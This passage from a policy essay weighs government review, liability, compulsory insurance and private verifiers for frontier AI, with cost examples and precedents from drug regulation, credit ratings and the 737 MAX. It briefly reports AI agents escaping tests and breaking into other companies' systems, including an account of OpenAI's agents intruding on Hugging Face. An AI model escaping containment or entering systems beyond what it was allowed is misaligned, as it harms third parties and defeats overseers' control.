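- Some of the lost benefits are themselves safety benefits, such as finding flaws in hospital software before criminals do.
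- Investors may not fund a project at all if they can't predict how long a review will take.

Other omitted factors make review look better. Developers already spend time testing their models, and if officials work alongside them, a two-month review might delay release by only two weeks. A developer that expects a review may also take more care beforehand, so the review could prevent harm even when it finds nothing. When reviewers find a problem, the developer can often fix it and release the model, so the public keeps most of the benefit.

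The $2 billion a month is the hardest figure to defend. It should include only the benefit the new model adds over existing ones. In the example of the 2,000 deaths, researchers could keep using the previous model during the review. Any treatment would also need years of clinical trials, so a two-month delay to the model might delay the treatment by much less. The true monthly cost could be close to zero for a small improvement and much more than $2 billion for a model that finds a cure no earlier model could have found.

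### Small companies

Drug regulation seems to have favoured large companies. In *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, Grabowski and Vernon found that innovation had become more concentrated in large multinational firms. They thought stricter regulation had been a major cause of higher research costs and risks.

Most AI bills try to avoid slowing innovation by exempting smaller developers. An early draft of the FRONTIER Act, released in June 2026, would have put its main safety duties only on frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The industry group NetChoice still objected that the audits and data-sharing rules could put trade secrets at risk. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, a safety group, replied that doing without outside auditors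 would be riskier. Leaks are a danger, especially when one auditor works for several rivals, but they are a reason to set security rules for auditors rather than to do without auditors.

A threshold based only on computing power can eventually cover small companies as computing gets cheaper. Anthropic's draft bill counts models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. In October, David Sacks wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks has a stake in the answer as a technology investor, but his logic is sound. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost $12.5 million in six years, and many more companies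 will be able to afford one.

Lawmakers could let officials raise the threshold as computing gets cheaper, or add a revenue test, as the FRONTIER Act does, but either change could exempt some dangerous models. A test of what the model can do would be better in principle, but someone would have to pay to test even the models that turn out to be exempt.

Complying with different rules in different states is another fixed cost. A large company can pay lawyers to follow 50 sets of rules far more easily than a start-up can. The June draft would have stopped states from regulating model development for three years, which much of the industry wanted. Rep. Sara Jacobs, by contrast, describes SAFE as "a floor – not a ceiling" that states can add to, according to her office.

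### Open-weight developers

In the summer of 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed a letter defending open-weight models. They argued that open weights increase competition, give users more control and can improve security, and they asked for targeted measures instead of sweeping restrictions. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, adds that many safety proposals assume one company makes a product, distributes it and can control what happens afterwards. An open-weight developer can't control what happens to a model after distributing it.

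Companies in this dispute have commercial interests at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Mike Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, notes that OpenAI and Google signed the letter a few days late and that Anthropic did not sign. He accuses Anthropic of opposing a ban in name while proposing rules that would remove what makes open models useful.

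The discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, whose rules Hashim and colleagues call ambitious, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The developer of a closed model can watch for such actions and cut off the account involved, but an open-weight developer can't. Unless the final law excludes altered copies, an open-weight developer might have to pay for what someone else's version does years after release.

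The sponsors have a good argument for applying these rules to frontier companies. Jacobs points out that these companies write their own rules while their models break out of tests and into other companies' systems. The argument is much weaker for a university group that adapts an older open model. Beyer said in November that the sponsors were still seeking expert comments, so they may still narrow the liability rules.

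One proposal is to regulate only deployment, the use of a model in a product or service, and not the publication of weights. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) argues that rules on publishing weights mostly spare the largest companies, which seldom publish theirs, and hurt open developers. Under a deployment rule, a hospital that put an open model into its diagnostic software would need to meet the standard, but the model's creator wouldn't. This would protect open research, but like other rules for particular applications, it wouldn't stop a criminal who downloads a dangerous model.

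European officials drew the line by capability instead. Under the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), free and open-source models could be exempt from the transparency commitments unless they were powerful enough to pose "systemic risk". The safety commitments applied only to models that posed such a risk, whether open or closed. This seems the best starting point, because publishing a weak model's weights does little harm, while publishing a very dangerous model's weights can't be undone.

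Legislators can also fix some problems by listening to developers. Slater reports that in recent debates over California bills, open-source developers identified rules that didn't suit them and won changes that preserved the bills' safety goals. But this took technical and legal expertise that many small projects lack, while large companies have whole departments for it.

### Would China get ahead?

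If American developers are six months ahead of Chinese ones and a review delays every release by two months, the American lead in released models falls to four months. The delays don't add up across releases, because developers can train the next model while officials review the current one. The lead could shrink further if developers lose revenue they would have spent on research. It could also shrink if officials had to approve a model before the company's own staff used it, as under SAFE, because developers use their newest models to build the next ones.

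The American government could still use a new model for defence or intelligence while its public release was under review. Military competition therefore depends less on release dates than on research and on how well companies protect their models from theft. Security requirements could help prevent theft, which would let a rival catch up immediately.

Chinese companies would have to pass the same review to offer their models officially in the United States, just as foreign drug makers need FDA approval. But people can download AI models, unlike medicines. If Chinese open-weight models stay available while American ones are under review, some users will switch to models that no American official has reviewed. Patients have similarly turned to unproven remedies while waiting for approved ones.

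China's review of public AI services can delay its companies too, but it does little to stop them from publishing model weights for the rest of the world. An agreement between governments on the most dangerous abilities would address this objection better than any domestic law. Blocking something that anyone can already download deprives users of a lot and protects almost nobody, so without such an agreement, a review makes most sense for abilities that foreign developers don't yet have.

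### When a premium works like a tax

Requiring insurance needn't delay a release, but the premium can be high enough to prevent one. A premium that matches the harm a developer is likely to cause adds no new cost, since someone has to bear that cost anyway. Insurers may charge more than that because they are uncertain about the risk or have no competitors, and the excess acts as a tax on innovation.

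Suppose a law requires $20 billion of cover and the chance of a full claim is 1% a year. Expected claims are $0.2 billion a year. If the insurer charges four times that amount, as in the earlier pricing example, the premium is $0.8 billion, and a developer that expects to earn $2 billion will still release the model. If the insurer also overestimates the risk threefold, the premium rises to $2.4 billion, and the developer cancels a release that would have brought the public another $10 billion of benefits.

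The same requirement would be much harder on a small company. A developer that expects to earn $50 million from a specialised medical model couldn't afford $20 billion of cover, because even a 0.25% premium would be $50 million. The required cover therefore has to depend on how much harm the model could do. Where a model has large public benefits that its developer can't charge for, the government could also pay a fixed grant towards the premium. Because the grant is fixed, the developer would still save the full amount of any reduction in the premium, so it would still have a reason to reduce risk.

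### Thresholds, deadlines and trust

These rules would directly burden very few models, as their supporters say, but thousands of products run on those models. A hospital waiting for a better model would also have to wait for its review. The number of models covered is therefore a poor measure of the rules' total burden.

The high threshold for blocking a model in Anthropic's draft would reduce wrongful blocks. But if every frontier model had to wait for a decision, a high threshold wouldn't shorten the wait for models that pass.

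A deadline for government review would limit delays if the law also specified what happens when time runs out. Under the pre-1962 drug rules, a company could go ahead unless the FDA objected in time. A similar rule for AI would protect developers from officials who do nothing, but it would let a dangerous model through if overworked reviewers missed the deadline. A sensible compromise would allow release after 30 days by default, except when the developer's own tests or the government's had already found a dangerous ability. The exception would need its own deadline, or officials could use it to delay every model.

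The most optimistic reply is that these rules would speed up the use of AI by making people trust it. The Future of Life Institute has argued that an effective liability system can make consumers more likely to trust and use new technologies. Allen makes a similar case for insurance, arguing that businesses may hesitate to adopt AI when their own insurers exclude it from coverage.

Peltzman considered the same possibility for medicines. If doctors had been avoiding good new drugs because they couldn't tell them from bad ones, FDA approval would have increased demand, and companies might have introduced more drugs despite the extra cost. They introduced fewer, and he found no strong evidence that each new drug sold more than before. Perhaps businesses that use AI worry more about hidden dangers than doctors did in the 1960s. Even so, a hospital may most need insurance for its own mistakes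 with AI, which a law requiring only frontier developers to carry insurance wouldn't provide.

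## Should insurance replace government review, or should the two be combined?

Insurance and government review fail in different ways, so the better choice depends on the harm. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared lawsuits with safety rules using four tests: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. He concluded that the law is broadly right to leave ordinary accidents mainly to lawsuits and to regulate serious hazards to health or the environment directly. Compulsory insurance falls on the lawsuit side of this comparison because an insurer pays only what its policyholder owes.

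### Four tests for frontier AI

Developers know their own models far better than officials do, which favours liability over regulation. But the government has classified intelligence about who is trying to build weapons, and it could collect incident reports from every developer. It is also easier to write one rule that suits about five frontier developers than one that suits thousands of different firms.

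A rich developer could pay for a $1 billion loss itself, and insurance could cover the loss if the developer wasn't rich. Neither a rich developer nor an insurer could pay for a $500 billion disaster.

Lawsuits can fail to hold AI developers responsible for both very small and very large harms. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, everyone could identify the victim and the company responsible. But someone who loses $300 to a model-written scam probably won't sue, and may never learn which model wrote it. If terrorists build a weapon with a model's help, the developer will argue that the terrorists caused the deaths.

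**Running costs.** *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) reports that only about half of the money from American injury cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the government's scheme for vaccine injuries. But lawsuits cost little when nothing goes wrong, while a reviewer has to examine safe models too. Reviewing a few frontier developers would still be cheap compared with what those companies spend, but reviewing every business that uses AI would cost far more.

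| | Moderate harm, such as a $1 billion cyberattack | Extreme harm, such as a $500 billion disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more? | Usually the developer, which favours liability | Nobody knows much, though government may know more about attackers |
| Can the developer pay? | Usually, with insurance, which favours liability | No, which favours review |
| Would victims sue? | Often, if they can trace the harm | Perhaps, but they couldn't collect most of the money |
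| What does each system cost? | Liability is cheaper if harm is rare | Either is cheap compared with the harm |

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in Lawfare, an online legal magazine, that lawsuits should play a secondary role in governing frontier AI, and that lawmakers who had to choose should probably prefer regulation. Weil disagreed in a reply also published by the Institute for Law & AI, arguing that liability directly addresses the externality that is central to the problem. Each position is reasonable for a different size of harm.

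### What each tool adds to the other

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) works out when it helps to use both liability and regulation. A firm spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)h. A firm that faces only lawsuits minimises x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), where q is the chance that victims sue and y is what the firm owns. It spends too little if q is below 1 or if h is larger than y. A regulator can require every firm to spend a minimum amount, but it can't see how much harm each firm might do, so it sets the minimum for an average firm.

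Suppose one developer could cause $1 billion of harm and another could cause $49 billion. For either, spending $500 million on safety leaves a 2% chance of an accident, and doubling the spending halves the chance. The table compares the results when victims have a 64% chance of making a developer pay in full and when they have a 4% chance. The last column adds both developers' safety spending to the harm expected from them.

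| $ millions | Safer developer spends | More dangerous developer spends | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible outcome | 100 | 700 | 1,600 |
| Safety standard alone | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Liability alone, 64% chance | 80 | 560 | 1,640 |
| Both, 64% chance | 100 | 560 | 1,635 |
| Liability alone, 4% chance | 20 | 140 | 4,160 |
| Both, 4% chance | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |

When lawsuits work fairly well, the regulator can cut the required safety spending from $500 million to $100 million. The more dangerous developer still spends much more than the minimum because it expects to pay for accidents, and the safer developer no longer wastes $400 million. When lawsuits hardly ever succeed, liability gives developers no reason to exceed the minimum, so safety depends entirely on how much spending the regulator requires.

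Developers have less reason to take care when they have too few assets to pay for the harm they could cause, just as they do when they are unlikely to be sued. Insurance can make up for the missing assets up to the policy limit, so for harms of a few billion dollars there is a good case for combining insurance with a fairly light review standard. For a $500 billion disaster, even a $20 billion policy covers only 4% of the harm, so nearly all the protection has to come from review.

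### The case for private verifiers

A government reviewer can have the legal power to stop a release and has no clients to lose. But it may be short of staff, and the companies or the president may influence it. *Modeling the Choice Between Regulation and Liability in Terms of Social Welfare* compares compulsory full insurance with a regulator that firms can capture. Either can be better, depending on factors such as how much prevention costs and how much it reduces accidents.

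Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a third kind of checker in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). The government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses several private regulators, and each AI company buys oversight from one of them. The regulators are meant to compete on price and efficiency, but not on how well they achieve the public goals, since the government holds them all to those.

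In their later paper, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Clark doubt that existing methods will produce good technical rules. Canada's toy rules specify how fast a flame may travel across a doll's fabric held at 45 degrees. AI laws require systems to be "robust" or "fair" without comparable precision, and leave the details to industry standards bodies. These bodies have mostly written procedures, such as having a responsible AI policy, rather than measurements. Private regulators would have a commercial reason to invent better tests.

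Ball's version is voluntary. A government commission licenses private bodies, which publish safety standards and audit their clients every year. A certified developer is protected from lawsuits over harm its customers cause by misusing a model, but loses that protection if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection also doesn't cover what a model does while the developer is using it internally, so OpenAI would still have been liable for the Hugging Face break-in.

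Ball defends this protection by comparing AI to the telephone network. Fraud victims can't sue the phone company, because people use phones for almost everything and no company could pay for all the bad uses. The comparison works well for a chatbot that helps someone write a dishonest letter, but less well for a model that gives expert help with a biological weapon, since a phone line adds no expertise and a developer can train its model to refuse.

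Ball was a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that turned his idea into model legislation. An early version of California's SB 813 would have shielded certified developers from lawsuits. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), California enacted a much weaker version in September 2026. That version lets the state approve independent verification organisations, but developers don't have to use them.

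### Would developers choose lenient auditors?

Weil argues that competition would make private verifiers less strict. Developers would look for the verifier that would pass them most easily, so strict verifiers would lose business. With only five possible clients of similar size, a verifier that worked for all of them would lose a fifth of its income if one left.

Ball anticipated this. If the commission revoked a verifier's licence, every developer it had certified would lose its legal protection, including those that had done nothing wrong, so careful developers would have a reason to avoid lax verifiers. Weil replies that officials would need considerable expertise to tell which verifiers were lax, and that private verifiers were meant to be used because the government lacked that expertise.

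Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supports the FRONTIER Act, expects reputation to help as well. He writes that no developer wants a verifier that charges more or is known for being slow or incompetent. But thorough checks are often slow and expensive, so a strict verifier could lose clients for the same reasons.

Weil's main precedent is the credit-rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid these agencies to rate bundles of mortgages. As Kalkar and colleagues describe, a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another, and investors relied on ratings that were badly wrong. A developer could do something similar under the FRONTIER Act, which lets it choose its own verifier.

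The same crisis also counts against Weil's remedy, which is to have insurers do the checking because they lose money when they are wrong. Bond insurers such as Ambac had promised to pay if mortgage securities failed, and the insurer AIG had sold similar protection. They had a lot of money at stake and still misjudged the risk, and AIG needed a government rescue. Weil does accept that bearing risk isn't enough alone, and that insurers also need adequate capital and clients who share the losses.

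The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees, rather than an outside auditor chosen by Boeing, do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX on the agency's behalf. The plane had software that could push its nose down because of one faulty sensor, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the software.

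This supports Weil's point that a government can't safely delegate work it no longer understands. But Boeing had liability insurance, and its insurers didn't catch the flaw either. The crashes cost the company an estimated $20 billion, so even a firm with a lot to lose can make this kind of mistake. AI insurers would need access to a developer's engineers and test results, as well as a financial reason to use that access.

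### Separating the client from the auditor

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends familiar remedies for some conflicts of interest: a public register of conflicts, a waiting period before staff move between an auditor and a company it audits, and limits on selling other services to the same client. It also notes that many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that develop it. A strict ban on share ownership could therefore leave very few people to do the work, at least until evaluators had trained more people.

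These measures don't stop a developer from replacing an auditor it dislikes. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. This access should help evaluators understand the models, but Kalkar and colleagues report that disagreements over publishing the findings already threaten the evaluators' independence.

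They propose a compulsory fund instead. Developers would pay fees into it, and an administrator independent of both sides would choose and pay the verifier. Part of the money would go to repeat tests that neither the developer nor the original verifier could prevent. If a developer withheld information, the verifier could report that there wasn't enough evidence instead of giving a pass.

This would remove the main reason for verifiers to be lenient, but also much of the competition that Hadfield and Clark wanted, since a developer couldn't leave a slow or incompetent verifier. One of the precedents fits only partly, because American public companies pay compulsory fees for the board that oversees their auditors but still choose the auditors themselves. A closer model is Britain's financial regulator, which can appoint an expert to review a firm and make the firm pay. Kalkar and Chowdhury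 work for evaluation organisations, which could benefit from such a fund.

Weil would have the insurer do the assessment, and it could hire the same specialists or pay an independent verifier. The verifier would then answer to a company that loses money if the assessment is wrong, as the early Underwriters Laboratories answered to fire insurers. Manufacturers pay for that laboratory's tests today, but Weil thinks this works because the people who buy a toaster are also the ones it might burn. Frontier AI, by contrast, can do much of its damage to people who never chose to use it.

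| | Government body | Independent verification organisation | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it risks by passing a dangerous model | Its reputation | Its licence | Its capital, up to the policy limit |
| What it risks by failing a safe one | Little | A client, unless a fund assigns the work | A premium |
| How it can stop a release | By order, if the law allows | By reporting to an authority | By refusing cover, if cover is compulsory |

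A developer can also shop for insurers, and the cheapest insurer may be the one that most underestimates the risk. Trout would accept only insurers with a high rating for financial strength, which would help, although insurers pay the agencies that rate them. Weil concedes that when harm far exceeds the policy limit, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor.

### Insurance for moderate harm and review for extreme harm

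The most natural way to combine insurance and government review is to have insurers handle losses small enough to insure and have the government review models for the risk of anything worse. For example, a developer might carry $2 billion of cover while officials check whether its model has abilities that could cause a pandemic or disable a power grid. Insurers and officials would then each concentrate on the harms they have the most reason to care about.

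But one weakness can cause both kinds of harm. An agent that escapes from a test might do $10 million of damage or $100 billion, depending on where it goes. If the insurer and officials each assume the other is checking containment, both may check it poorly. The law should require both to check it and to share their findings, which insurers might otherwise keep private.

Insurance could also crowd out regulation. If insurers seemed to have AI under control, Congress might see no need to fund government experts, and nobody would be prepared for the risks that insurers can't cover. Insurers might lobby against stricter liability because it would raise the claims they have to pay.

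Trout takes the crowding-out problem seriously but thinks private and public rules can strengthen each other. Firms may cooperate with a private regulator because they fear a public one, and insurers sometimes develop safety measures that government later requires, as happened with airbags. On lobbying, he cites a study of changes to American injury law that found surprisingly little evidence that insurers had much influence.

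Insurance has worked alongside strict federal regulation in nuclear power, but it was a poor substitute for regulation in computer security. Congress might underfund CAISI's reviews if it thought insurers had solved the problem. Lawmakers could reduce that danger by funding the reviews with fees charged to developers.

### Proof of insurance as a condition of release

A licensing regime could require developers to show that they have insurance before they release a model. Weil points out that drivers, contractors and nuclear operators already have to prove they can pay for harm. He thinks Congress could connect verification to insurance by amending the FRONTIER Act, which provides for licensed verifiers and federal oversight.

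If insurance and government review were combined, a developer would need two approvals, so more harmless models would be blocked. Suppose the reviewer wrongly blocks 5% of harmless models and insurers refuse to cover 10% of them. If these errors are independent, 14.5% of harmless models stay off the market. But the two checks may also catch more of the dangerous models. If the reviewer catches half of them and the insurer would independently catch 40%, together they catch 70%. If the insurer simply relies on the reviewer's tests, however, the developer would be paying for a second assessment that repeats the first, and the two might still catch only about half.

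An insurer could also refuse coverage for reasons unrelated to safety, such as losses on hurricanes, and a developer has no right to appeal. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects them not to offer policies much above $500 million. His fallback is for the government to threaten to make insurers form a joint underwriting association to share a risk that none of them wanted alone. This would keep a shortage of insurance from becoming a ban, but insurers forced to take part might charge a great deal and do little to improve safety.

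The law would also need to specify what happens when a policy ends. A developer could take a model offline if its insurer refused to renew, but thousands of hospitals and businesses might depend on it. A grace period of a few months would protect them, if someone still had to pay for any harm during it. For open-weight models, the law would have to require developers to buy longer cover before publication.

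### Compliance as a defence in court

Lawmakers could also make developers that pass a review harder to sue. In Ball's main proposal, certification would block lawsuits over customers' misuse. He also suggests a milder option, in which a court would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Connecticut's 2026 pilot scheme is milder still, since certification can help a company's case but doesn't fully protect it.

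American law varies on whether government approval protects a company from lawsuits. The Supreme Court has largely protected makers of medical devices that passed the FDA's strictest review from lawsuits under state law, but it has let patients sue over FDA-approved warnings on brand-name drugs.

The argument for a defence is that developers need to know their legal position. Ball worries that judges and juries without technical knowledge would write the first real safety rules for AI, and that one bad ruling could set American companies back by months. A defence would also give developers a reason to accept a voluntary review.

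But if meeting the standard protects a developer from every lawsuit, the developer has no reason to do more than the standard requires. In the earlier example with a 64% chance of having to pay, the more dangerous developer spent $560 million on safety, although the standard required only $100 million. With complete protection, it would spend only the required amount, and the total cost to society would rise from about $1.6 billion to $5.2 billion. The regulator could bring this down to $2 billion by raising the standard to $500 million, but the safer developer would then have to spend that much too.

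Complete protection from liability would also undermine compulsory insurance, because an insurer has no reason to check safeguards against misuse it will never have to pay for.

Ball suggests that lawmakers could limit the protection to smaller harms, such as incidents with less than $500 million of property damage. Developers would still be liable for the worst disasters, but this would remove lawsuits where they work best, since developers can usually pay for smaller harms. If the standard is new and unproven, it makes more sense to let a developer use its certificate as evidence of care and let the injured person show what the reviewers missed.
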